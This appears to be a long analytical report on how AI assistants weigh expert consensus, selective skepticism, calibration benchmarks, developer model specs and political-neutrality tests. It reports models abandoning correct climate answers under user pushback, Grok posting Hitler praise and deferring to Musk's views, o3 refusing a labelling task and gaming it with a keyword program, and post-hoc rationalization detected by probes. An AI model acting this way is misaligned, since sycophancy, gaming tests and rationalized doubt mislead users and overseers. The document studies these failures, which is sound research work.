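A hundred papers that analyze the same survey share its errors, so their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. The same is true of ten health agencies that all adopt one outside review.

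Social pressure makes a consensus weaker evidence by discouraging critics. If researchers expect to lose jobs or grants for challenging a claim, the chance of exposing a false one might fall from 50 to 10 percent per decade. A false claim would then have about a 73 percent chance of surviving 30 years, and a true claim would be only 1.4 times as likely as a false one to survive that long, down from 8 times. People who reject a consensus very often allege this kind of pressure, so the allegation needs evidence. That evidence could be that journals rejected sound dissenting work, or that researchers gave different answers in anonymous surveys than in public.

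Agreement also means little when a group selects its members by their beliefs. Nearly all homeopaths think homeopathy works, but people who doubt it rarely become homeopaths, so homeopaths would agree whether it worked or not. And experts can agree on a question outside their field. Nuclear engineers know how likely a reactor is to fail, but whether a country should build one also depends on costs and on how much risk its citizens will accept.

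### When an official body and researchers disagree

People often learn what researchers think from an official body, such as a health agency. This usually works well, because the agency employs scientists to review the evidence. But an agency's position can lag behind the research or depart from it for political reasons.

In March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne." That July, 239 scientists signed an open letter asking health authorities to recognize airborne spread, but the WHO's public guidance did not describe it plainly until 2021. Many of the signatories studied how small particles move through air, while the WHO relied heavily on specialists in hospital infection control. In the summer of 2020, an assistant could have truthfully reported that there was no consensus on either side, that the WHO's denial was stronger than the evidence, and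 that the researchers who knew most about airborne particles disagreed with it.

An official statement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that officials would have written something else if the claim were false. Kennedy, who ordered the CDC to revise its page on vaccines and autism after years of criticizing vaccines, would probably have wanted the same wording whatever the studies had found. The revised page therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, which means it provides almost no evidence either way. The same is true of welcome statements, since an agency's assurance that a vaccine is safe would be equally uninformative if the agency would have given it whatever its scientists found.

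The assistant's answer should depend on what the user asks. If a parent asks for the CDC's position, the assistant should give it, including the revised wording. If the parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the assistant should answer from the research and say that large studies have found no link. It should then mention that the CDC's website has cast doubt on this since November 2025 and explain why the two differ. Otherwise, a parent who later finds the page might conclude that the assistant had hidden it. A model whose training data ends before the change could also wrongly cite the CDC for a statement the agency has since withdrawn.

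### Deference, independent judgment or neutral reporting

Most disagreements about how assistants should treat experts are over whether to defer to the consensus, weigh the evidence independently, or report the main views without choosing among them.

#### The case for deference

The best argument for deferring to expert consensus is that it leads to fewer errors. Suppose experts are right on 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions with a clear consensus. Suppose also that an assistant that ignores them and weighs the evidence itself is right 80 percent of the time, and that its errors are unrelated to theirs. It will correctly disagree with the experts on 40 of the 50 questions they get wrong, and wrongly disagree on 190 of the 950 they get right. Its disagreements will be right only 40 times in 230, or 17 percent of the time. For them to be more likely right than wrong, the assistant would need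 to be right more than 95 percent of the time, which is more often than the experts.

The main objection to deference is that it repeats the experts' mistakes. In the early 1980s most specialists blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren presented evidence that a bacterium caused most ulcers, but an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend treating such ulcers with antibiotics until 1994. For about a decade, a deferential assistant would have given many patients outdated advice. Deference also requires judgment, because someone has to decide that gastroenterologists are the experts on ulcers and that homeopaths are not. And if researchers consult an assistant that always repeats the prevailing view, their judgments become less independent and their agreement becomes weaker evidence.

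#### The case for independent judgment

Someone has to weigh the evidence directly, or there would be no consensus to defer to. An assistant can read more papers than any specialist, and many users ask about subjects where experts disagree or have not yet caught up with new results. In some fields, evidence alone can settle a question. If a computer has checked a proof, it doesn't matter how many mathematicians had expected the theorem to be false.

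The assistant in the example is less reliable than the experts but also has useful information. The experts are right about 99 percent of the time when it agrees with them and about 83 percent of the time when it disagrees. So it should treat its own judgment as one more piece of evidence, which can lower its confidence in the consensus without overturning it. This is more accurate than ignoring either the experts or its own analysis.

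But the assistant has to check every subject in the same way, so that its 190 mistaken objections are spread across all kinds of questions. If it checked only the consensus on vaccines and climate change, all of its mistaken objections would be about those two subjects, and users would see selective skepticism. The assistant's errors may also be related to the experts' errors, because it learned much of what it knows from their writing. In that case, its agreement would add less than the calculation suggests. Models can also give too much credit to an argument because it sounds methodical, as Pradhan and Goley found when they gave models impossible statistics.

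#### The case for neutral reporting

Neutral reporting leaves conclusions to the user. OpenAI (2025) argued for this approach in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. It said that forming opinions is "a core part of human autonomy" and that an assistant should help humanity without shaping it. One company's model may talk to hundreds of millions of people. If it gently pushed all of them toward the same view of abortion or taxes, it would influence public opinion more than any newspaper, and many of them might not notice.

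This argument is strong for questions of value but much weaker for questions of fact. An assistant that reports views has to decide which ones to include and how much space to give each. If it gives one paragraph to researchers who find no link between vaccines and autism and another to people who believe in one, it creates false balance by presenting a settled question as if both sides had comparable support. OpenAI's first Model Spec, in 2024, included an example in which a user insisted that the Earth was flat. In the recommended reply, the assistant said that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it wasn't there to persuade anyone. The assistant had already explained the scientific view, but a user could reasonably have taken the polite retreat as a concession.

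Reporting how many experts hold each view avoids much of the problem, but an assistant can still be selective about which claims it attributes to experts. If it states that aspirin reduces fever but writes that "according to scientists" vaccines don't cause autism, it implies that only the vaccine claim is open to dispute. Someone checking for asymmetric doubt should therefore also check which facts a model attributes to others and which it states without attribution.

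### What developers tell their models

#### OpenAI

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to answer factual questions from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support." On topics with several perspectives, models were to give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support." These two measures can conflict, because many people accept claims with little evidence behind them, and the passage didn't specify whose acceptance should count. On questions with no valid opposing view, OpenAI warned against "false neutrality or excessive qualifications," though it didn't want the assistant to try to persuade the user.

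OpenAI's closest rule to a ban on selective skepticism was in a section on fairness, which called for the same reasoning and standards in similar situations. In its example, a user submits the same proof of the Pythagorean theorem twice, once with the name Mike and once with Maria, and the model should give both the same grade. The section was mainly about demographic traits, but the rule could equally apply to two similar studies with opposite results.

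Developers who built products on OpenAI's models could override the default of objectivity. In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI expected it to comply even though the user might not know of the instruction. A user might therefore encounter an unequal standard set by a developer rather than OpenAI.

OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around the values of faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency include being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the model can now take a side when asked, but should otherwise approach questions objectively.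 In the 2025 version, the sample answers to a question about affirmative action included "I don't have any opinions on that," and one reply to a user who insisted on a side was to flip an imaginary coin. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The flat Earth example has an obvious answer because the evidence, the experts and every official body agree. An example in which a health agency contradicts the research would be more useful.

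#### Anthropic

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the values and behavior it wants them to have. The company uses the document in training and says it directly shapes Claude's behavior, though Claude may not always live up to it.

Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes Anthropic's list of honesty traits, which includes being calibrated, meaning that Claude's stated confidence should match how often it is right. Anthropic wants Claude to base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with "official scientific or government bodies." It also asks Claude to offer balanced information on contested questions, but to state clear facts plainly, such as the roundness of the Earth, even if some people won't like them. Giving a vague answer to avoid controversy would count as "epistemic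 cowardice," a fault also listed in *Claude's Constitution*, a summary of the constitution.

This is close to independent judgment and has the same weakness. A model that overrates its own reasoning could use the passage about official bodies to dismiss a sound scientific assessment. The wording doesn't distinguish between an agency that has departed from the research and one that represents it accurately, so Claude has to work out which kind it is dealing with.

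Anthropic also asks Claude to hold convenient conclusions to "the same (and ideally higher) standards of scrutiny as inconvenient ones." Requiring the same standard forbids selective skepticism. The phrase "ideally higher" makes the standard unequal, which can be justified as a correction if a model is known to favor convenient conclusions. If the model has no such bias, or the correction is too large, it will judge convenient conclusions too harshly.

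#### xAI

In May 2025, xAI published system prompts that included one for the feature that lets X users tag Grok in a post. The prompt told Grok to be "extremely skeptical," not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media," and to hold only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality." It also told Grok to treat search results as a first pass rather than as its own beliefs, and to express uncertainty when unsure.

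There is a reasonable case for this wording, since models tend to repeat whatever is most common in their training data, news reports contain errors, and nobody should defer blindly to anything. The wording alone also doesn't seem enough to produce Holocaust denial, because Grok went back to affirming the Holocaust death toll after xAI said it had restored this prompt.

In early July 2025, xAI began instructing Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to repeat this to the user. It also added a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were "well substantiated." xAI removed that line from the prompt for replies on X after Grok posted praise of Hitler there, but later blamed a different instruction, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." The programmer Simon Willison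 found that this text appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. Outsiders therefore couldn't use that history to work out exactly which instructions had been in force.

Grok 4, released that same month, had almost the opposite problem. xAI had told it not to defer to mainstream authority, but when users asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company's views. Willison reported that xAI responded by adding a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

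Later versions of the Grok 4 prompt kept the instruction about media bias and included another not to trust outside web pages about Grok's own identity and preferences. The second instruction is easier to defend because it covers one narrow subject and xAI had a documented reason for it. Grok had searched for its own surname and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler."

### The US order on "woke AI"

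US government purchasing rules address a version of these questions. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which lets agencies buy only language models developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity," and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality," bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

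Vendors can satisfy the neutrality requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and the order discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights. New contracts must include the principles. A vendor that loses its contract for breaking the terms and not fixing the problem in a reasonable time has to pay the cost of shutting the system down. The order allows exceptions for national security systems, and it doesn't regulate what companies sell to the public.

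The truth-seeking principle is compatible with any careful policy on consensus. It doesn't define truth by an agency's position, so a model sold to the health department could tell staff that research contradicts the CDC's page and still comply with the principle's wording. But the agency decides whether to cancel the contract, and a vendor may not want to risk finding out that the agency interprets "truthful" differently.

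The order is less even-handed about ideology. Its only example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it defines to include "concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers dispute how well tests of unconscious bias predict behavior, and that dispute should be settled by evidence. The order classes the concept as ideology in advance, which gives vendors a reason to make their models doubt research that supports it more than research that doesn't.

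Supporters can point out that DEI is only an example and that the neutrality principle covers all dogmas. The order also cites real failures, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Another of its examples is a model's answer that nobody should misgender a person even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI used nearly the same question in its Model Spec, where the correct answer was that misgendering one person to stop a nuclear war would be acceptable. A fair way to apply the order would be to run each test in both political directions and hold the vendor to the same standard.

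### Trusting or distrusting a class of sources

An instruction not to defer blindly to mainstream media is good advice taken literally, but it applies equally to anonymous posts, company press releases and Elon Musk. Naming only one kind of source implies that the others need less checking. Suppose a mainstream source supports a claim that began at even odds, and a fringe source denies it. If the two are equally reliable, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, their reports should cancel out and leave the claim at 50 percent. If an instruction leads the model to give the mainstream report a ratio of only 3, the odds become 3 to 9, and the claim's probability falls to 25 percent.

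Nearly all mainstream sources agree on vaccines, climate change and the Holocaust, so a model that doubts every mainstream source is in effect doubting the conclusion they share. The model may look consistent because it applies one rule to all these sources, but it will doubt the mainstream conclusion in every such dispute, even if nobody mentioned vaccines or the Holocaust in the prompt.

An instruction to trust a class of sources can do the same thing in reverse. If the model treats the mainstream report as having a ratio of 27, the odds become 27/9, and the probability rises to 75 percent. That is just as unfair in this example, where the two sources are equally reliable, but real sources often differ. A medical journal that publishes its methods, faces critics and retracts bad papers deserves more trust than an anonymous account that does none of this. Giving the journal more weight is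 principled as long as the difference in weight matches the difference in track record. Distrust can be justified in the same way. For example, a developer could reasonably tell a model to be wary of studies funded by companies that sell the product.

Even a justified label can go out of date. If a developer had written "trust the CDC on vaccines" into a system prompt in 2024, the instruction would have been sensible that year. After the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025, the same instruction would have led the model to doubt that vaccines don't cause autism. The instruction "distrust government health agencies" would have led the model to the right answer about the new page, but only by luck, and after a year of wrongly doubting the old one.

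Developers could tell a model what makes a source reliable instead of giving it a list of trusted names. For example, a reliable source explains its methods, corrects its errors and has published results that went against its interests. These criteria apply equally to the CDC before and after the change and to Musk's posts. They are harder to follow than a list, because checking a track record takes time and denialists can imitate the look of a careful report. A model answering a quick question will often have to judge by reputation anyway. It should give up that judgment if the source's methods change, which it can notice only by reading the source's recent work.

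## Do assistants keep settled and contested questions apart?

An assistant distinguishes settled from contested questions if the confidence it expresses matches how much researchers agree. Selective skepticism blurs this distinction by adding doubt to a settled question. In the experiments so far, models correctly answer most questions about settled climate facts but abandon many of those answers when a user objects, and they often overstate findings that scientists consider uncertain.

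### Calibration and the Brier score

If a calibrated model says it is 80 percent sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them should be right. One widely used measure of calibration, the Brier score, takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), squares it, and averages the results. For an answer given with 90 percent confidence, the two possible results are:

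right: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01

wrong: (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81

Lower scores are better. A model that always says 90 percent but is right only 60 percent of the time averages 0.33. If it always said 60 percent, it would average 0.24, the best score any single number could get, so the score rewards honest reporting.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models this way on 200 multiple-choice questions. Some were nearly impossible to answer, such as the color of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence each time would score 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than random guessing. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, despite getting only 70.5 percent of the answers right, compared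 with Gemini's 82.7 percent. The volunteer's confidence must therefore have been a better guide to which answers were wrong.

A model can be selectively skeptical even if its overall calibration is good. Suppose a model assigns 80 percent confidence to each of 100 claims about vaccines, 99 of which are true, and to each of 100 claims about diet, 61 of which are true. In all, 160 of the 200 claims are true, so the model is perfectly calibrated on average. Yet its confidence is far too low for the vaccine claims and too high for the diet claims. A tester would have to score each subject separately to see this.

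### Questions without an answer key

A tester can check whether a model's confidence rises with the strength of expert agreement, even on questions whose answers are unknown. For example, historians disagree about what caused the collapse of Bronze Age civilizations, so a tester can't mark a model's answer right or wrong, or calculate a Brier score for it.

One way to measure this is to put the experts' confidence and the model's on the same scale and calculate a slope, which is how much the model's confidence rises, on average, when the experts' rises by one step. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0 means the model is no more confident in well-established claims than in doubtful ones. The tester also needs the bias, which is the average of the model's confidence minus the experts'. A model that gives every claim the same low confidence and one that gives every claim the same high confidence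 both have a slope of 0, but the first has a negative bias and the second a positive one.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, provides suitable expert ratings. Its scientists label many statements in its reports as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on the evidence and how much experts agree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023) collected 8,094 of these statements in *ClimateX*. They hid the labels on 300 and asked three models to supply them.

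GPT-4 did best, with 47 percent correct after seeing four examples. Without examples, its slope was only 0.22, but its bias was almost zero (+0.04, where one step on the scale counts as 1). With a slope that low, the bias was near zero because GPT-4's overconfidence about weak findings canceled out its underconfidence about strong ones. All three models overstated the certainty of statements that the IPCC had given low or medium confidence.

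Some of the correct labels may have come from memory. The slopes were about twice as steep for the report published before GPT-3.5's knowledge cutoff as for the two published afterwards. The reports also cover different topics, so Lacombe and colleagues couldn't be sure what caused the difference.

#### Newer models and search

The same researchers repeated the test on newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The table shows some of the results.

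| Who or what supplied the label | Correct |
|---|---|
| Three people without climate expertise | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% |
| Small model trained on the other ClimateX statements | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89% |

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence may matter more than the ability to reason about it. But the IPCC's reports are online and print each label after its statement, so the search may simply have found the label. An assistant that looked up the IPCC's rating and reported it would serve a user well, but the result doesn't show that a model can judge how settled a question is when no panel of experts has rated it.

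The wording of the statements also hints at the correct labels. OpenAI's o3 refused to label all 300 statements directly and eventually wrote a short program that chose labels based on words in each sentence, such as "high" for sentences containing "very likely." The program labeled 41 percent correctly, almost as many as GPT-4. A model could therefore score moderately well without knowing anything about the climate.

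Mixtral 8x22B, an open model, shows why the slope and the bias have to be reported separately. Its slope of 0.36 was the highest the researchers mention, but its bias of +0.42 was also one of the largest. Its confidence followed the experts' more closely than the weaker models' confidence did, but it was too high overall.

Longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash more confident. It overstated the IPCC's confidence by 6 percent on average with no reasoning and by 21 percent with a moderate amount. The effect on accuracy was less clear. Accuracy was 42 percent with no reasoning, 45 percent with a little, 36 percent with more, and 42 percent with the maximum. The 3-point gain is only about ten statements out of 300, which could be chance.

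The researchers found a similar rise in confidence outside climate science. They used 1,053 ratings by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, which classifies chemicals and other agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Flash classified 67 percent correctly with no reasoning and about 62 percent with some. Its overconfidence rose from 16 to 36 percent.

Models can also overstate dangers. *Climate in the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, compared GPT models' ratings of climate impacts with the IPCC's and found that the models systematically overestimated the impacts. Someone who looked only for climate denial would miss this error.

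#### Counting hedges

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) describes a test that is closer to normal use than asking a model for a confidence label. One language model, the auditor, asks another natural questions, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation, and a program counts the hedges in the replies. The auditor searches for contested subjects on which more than 33 percent of answers contain no hedge.

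The 33 percent limit is a judgment call. The program would also count a stock disclaimer the same as an explanation of what researchers disagree about. A model that hedged on everything would pass this part of the test, so the benchmark also covers settled topics.

### The UNESCO report on climate answers

UNESCO and University College London presented a much larger study of climate answers, covering up to 33 models, at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), the best models answered 88 to 96 percent of textbook-style questions correctly. Their scores fell to between 71 and 77 percent when they had to say whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim.

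The models did worst on policy. Researchers asked 656 policy questions, including whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. Kitson (2026) reported in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that the models averaged 33.8 percent on these combinations, where guessing would give 33.3 percent. The researchers took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a climate policy simulator, so the score measures agreement with one simulation. Still, a well-calibrated assistant should sound much less sure about how two policies interact than about what causes global warming.

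Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6 percent in English but 78.3 percent in Swahili. The comparison covered five models in 13 languages (Heath, 2026, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*).

#### What happened when users objected

In another experiment, the researchers challenged 15 models on their correct answers. They began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented fabricated evidence. The models had answered about 90 percent of neutral questions correctly, but all 15 abandoned correct answers under pressure. Some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement.

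*AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users pushed back. If accuracy started near 90 percent, it ended between 55 and 59 percent. On that assumption, the models kept more than six in ten of their correct answers through every challenge, including fabricated evidence, and gave up about three in ten after an objection with no evidence.

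Those three in ten are the hardest to excuse. An anonymous user's "I don't think that is right" is almost no evidence about the climate, because a user who rejects climate science would say it whether the answer was right or wrong. Fabricated evidence is harder to handle, since a model without search can't check it, but one unfamiliar study should barely change a model's confidence in something as well supported as the role of carbon dioxide.

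Global Issues reports totals across the 15 models but no scores for each model, so readers can't tell whether the strongest models resisted better than the others or whether a few weak ones account for most of the drop. A developer or user choosing between models would need those scores.

The models' behavior fits the definition of sycophancy more clearly than that of selective skepticism. To find out whether it was also selective, a tester could push equally hard in the opposite direction, for example by insisting that global warming will make the whole planet uninhabitable by 2050. A model that resisted this claim but backed down on carbon dioxide's role in warming would be holding the two claims to different standards.

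### Small models and skeptical users

A July 2026 study of three small open models, *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, seemed to find the opposite. It analyzed 135,000 single answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In some prompts the user asked about established facts, and in others the user asserted a common myth, which the model ought to correct. The user's tone was neutral, concerned, mildly skeptical or strongly skeptical.

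None of the three models responded to skepticism about climate change with false balance. When the user was strongly skeptical, Llama nearly tripled its use of phrases asserting the consensus, Qwen used somewhat more of them, and Mistral hardly changed. Users who sounded concerned had almost no effect on any of the models. A separate judge compared pairs of Llama's answers and picked the one given to the strong skeptic as more assertive 64 percent of the time, so phrase counts aren't the only evidence of the shift.

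A user's doubts don't change the evidence, so they shouldn't change the model's confidence in either direction. But a model can reasonably explain a consensus more firmly to someone who questions it, just as a teacher spends longer on a point that a student disputes.

Under strong skepticism, Llama's score for assertive language fell by 0.050 when it rebutted vaccine myths but rose by 0.133 when it rebutted climate myths. The consensus is very strong in both fields, so its strength doesn't explain the difference. This is the study's closest result to selective skepticism, but the drop was small and occurred in one of three models, and a rebuttal with fewer assertive phrases can still be correct. Qwen responded to skepticism in much the same way on both topics.

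Minjong Cheon's study also tested whether the models' internal activity reflected the user's attitude. Simple classifiers using the internal activity of Llama and Qwen could perfectly separate neutral from strongly skeptical questions, but for Mistral they were right only 72 percent of the time. Cheon concludes that Mistral appeared steady mostly because it did not detect the skepticism. If so, its steadiness in single answers is a poor guide to how it would behave with a more insistent user.

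### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict.

| | UNESCO and UCL | *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 15, described as leading models | Three small open models |
| When the user expresses doubt | After a correct answer | In the question itself |
| Main measure | Whether the answer is still correct | How often assertive phrases appear |

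The timing of the doubt probably matters most. A user who says "I think climate change is overblown, but what causes it?" expresses doubt before the model has answered, while one who says "I don't think that is right" is criticizing something the model wrote. In ordinary conversation, people often say the latter because there was a mistake, and assistants learn from such conversations to apologize and correct themselves.

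*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* offers some support for this explanation. When Cheon extended the climate conversations to five turns, with the user growing steadily more skeptical and finally conspiratorial, Llama's statements of fact weakened by 0.38 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and Qwen's answers also weakened. But Llama's rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50 points, and Mistral began to push back. The number of questions was modest, but longer pressure seems to change models' behavior without always making them give in. In the UNESCO experiment, most of the answers that changed did so after only one objection, so the length of the conversation can't be the whole explanation.

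The different measures could also explain part of the conflict. A model can use more phrases like "scientists agree" and still get a detail wrong, or stop using them and still answer correctly.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. Stronger models should hold on to facts better because they have more factual knowledge, but earlier research cited by Cheon found that making models larger and training them to follow instructions can increase sycophancy. The small models may also have responded less to the user's attitude, as Mistral seems to have done. Running Llama, Qwen and Mistral through UNESCO's series of challenges, and scoring the answers both ways, would separate these explanations.

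### Tests of political even-handedness

Testers usually compare how a model treats the two sides of political questions. OpenAI published a test of political bias in October 2025, and Anthropic published one the next month that other researchers have since adopted.

Anthropic's method uses paired prompts. A tester might ask a model for an essay in favor of raising the minimum wage and, in a separate conversation, for an essay against it. In the version Amayuelas and colleagues used, a judge model reads both conversations and chooses one of three verdicts on whether the model was even-handed. The judge also rates how fully each answer complied with the request, on a five-level scale. It then scores how much each answer hedged with opposing arguments, expressions of uncertainty or other caveats. The hedging gap is the difference between the two answers' hedging scores.

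That gap directly measures unequal doubt. If a model writes a confident essay for a higher minimum wage and fills the opposing essay with caveats, the gap shows the difference, even when each essay looks reasonable by itself. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), Anthropic's prompts cover 60 categories and nine kinds of task.

#### When equal treatment is a mistake

The same gap in hedging can be correct if one side has much better evidence. A model needs few caveats to explain why the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, but it should object if asked to explain why the vaccine does. In the table, three invented models receive one pair of prompts on a disputed question and one on a settled question. The numbers show how much more each model hedges for one side than for the other on a five-point scale.

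| Question | Follows the evidence | Hedges equally | Favors one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a modest rise in the minimum wage cost jobs? (Economists disagree) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Does the MMR vaccine cause autism? (Researchers agree that it doesn't) | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average gap | 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

A score that rewarded the smallest gap would rank the second model highest, even though it gives false balance on vaccines. It would also penalize the first model for being right about vaccines. The test should catch the third model's unjustified gap on the minimum wage, but the average mixes it with a justified gap.

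A bad scoring rule can do more harm once developers train on it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes an experiment on making models more even-handed, for which its researchers generated 3,240 new pairs in Anthropic's categories. Training a model to minimize the gap on settled questions as well could teach it to doubt well-established facts.

#### How later tests handle the problem

*NewsBench* (2026), a test of how models report news, sensibly classifies each prompt as, for example, factual, loaded or normative (about what ought to be done), and applies a different standard of neutrality to each class. A model should correct a false premise in a loaded question without overcorrecting, but should balance the views on a normative one. The standards also forbid one-sided framing disguised as nuance, a description that fits some selective skepticism.

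This solution depends on how each question is classified. "Should the government ban this pesticide?" is normative, but a good answer also needs facts about what the pesticide does, and the two parts need different treatment. *NewsBench* also covers only left and right in American politics so far.

A model can also look fair by saying very little, so *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scores helpfulness along with neutrality. Its grading instructions single out answers that list facts about both sides and then conclude with a line like "X remains a significant debate." This should catch an assistant that calls a settled question a debate to avoid giving a verdict. It could be too strict on questions of value, where a user may reasonably want the arguments without the assistant's verdict.

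*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead defines an answer as neutral if people on both sides approve of it about equally. In a large survey of Americans, default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal. Grok's default answers got much less approval than other answers did. Answers written for balance got more than 90 percent of the approval that one-sided answers got from their own side.

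That is encouraging for disputes over values, because it means an assistant can satisfy most people without picking a side. Equal approval from both sides would be a poor standard for settled facts, because if most people on one side reject a fact, an assistant could make approval more equal by stating it less clearly. In the UNESCO experiment, models that abandoned their claim about the role of carbon dioxide would probably have pleased the users who objected.

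A model may also treat parties differently because it handles uncertainty poorly, even if it favors none of them. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models convey parties' positions on election issues in Germany and the Netherlands. With good information, models scored between 94 and 99 percent for every German party. The gaps between parties grew when information was missing, vague or contradictory. In the worst case, with no information, Alibaba's Qwen scored 28 points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the others.

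Most of the gaps came from the calibration and source-faithfulness parts of the score, and impartiality contributed little. For example, models sometimes combined contradictory statements into a position the party hadn't taken. Telling such a model to be more impartial might therefore not help much, because it would still need to recognize when it lacked the information to answer.

#### Combining fairness with expert agreement

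Paired prompts would work better on a mix of settled and disputed questions if testers compared each hedging gap with the strength of expert agreement, as in the climate tests. The gap should be near zero where experts are evenly divided and grow as their agreement increases. In the invented example, the first model follows this pattern, the second model's gap stays the same regardless of agreement, and the third has a gap even where experts are evenly divided.

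Testers still have to decide which questions are settled, and they could pass off a political opinion as a fact by listing it as settled. Using ratings that experts published before the test, such as the IPCC's, would make this harder. The list should also include facts unwelcome to each political side, such as the human causes of global warming and the low number of deaths per unit of energy from nuclear power. If a model hedged much more on one of these than on the other, despite equally strong expert agreement, that would be evidence of selective skepticism that an ordinary paired test could miss.

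## Does a model's written reasoning produce its doubt or defend it?

A model that writes out a chain of thought gives its reasons for doubting a claim before its verdict. Those reasons may have led to the verdict, or the model may have reached the verdict first and written reasons to fit it, as people do when they reason toward a conclusion they want. Researchers call the second case post-hoc reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that the order of the text can't show which happened, because the reasoning comes before the answer either way. It describes a test in which researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and ask the model to answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the last, the later sentences probably didn't decide it.

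Post-hoc reasoning can be good. A doctor who recognizes measles at a glance can still explain the diagnosis correctly. But it is dangerous when the verdict is an unjustified doubt, because objections are easy to find. Suppose critics could question 20 features of a typical medical study, such as its size and length, and that each has a one-in-four chance of being a real weakness. The average study then has five weaknesses, and only about 3 in 1,000 have none. Someone who has already rejected the study needs only one weakness to mention and can skip asking how much it matters, which someone still forming a verdict has to do. If a colleague shows that the weakness makes no difference, there are usually others to mention.

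One way to tell whether the reasoning produced the doubt or defends it is to fix the flaw the model named. If the model then finds a new objection, as the Science Czar did, its verdict probably came before its reasoning, unless it would raise the same objections to a trial with the opposite result.

### Looking for rationalization in a model's activations

Researchers can also look inside the model. As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. A probe is a small statistical program that predicts something about the model from its activations. Researchers record the activations for many questions, label each recording with what the model went on to do, and train the probe to predict the labels. They then test it on new questions.

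Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to look for rationalization in three small open models, Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that favored one option. The hint was an expert's suggestion, a tag in the prompt's formatting that marked an option as correct, or an earlier answer presented as the model's own. Mirtaheri and Belkin labeled a response "motivated" if the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, and "aligned" if the model would have given that answer anyway. With the first two kinds of hint, they left out responses that mentioned the hint.

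The probes had to distinguish motivated responses from aligned ones. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano did the same task after reading the hint, the full reasoning and the answer. Probes applied before the model wrote any reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. In a harder test, the early probes also had to rule out cases where the model would resist the hint. Given one motivated case and one other, they scored the motivated case higher 65 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

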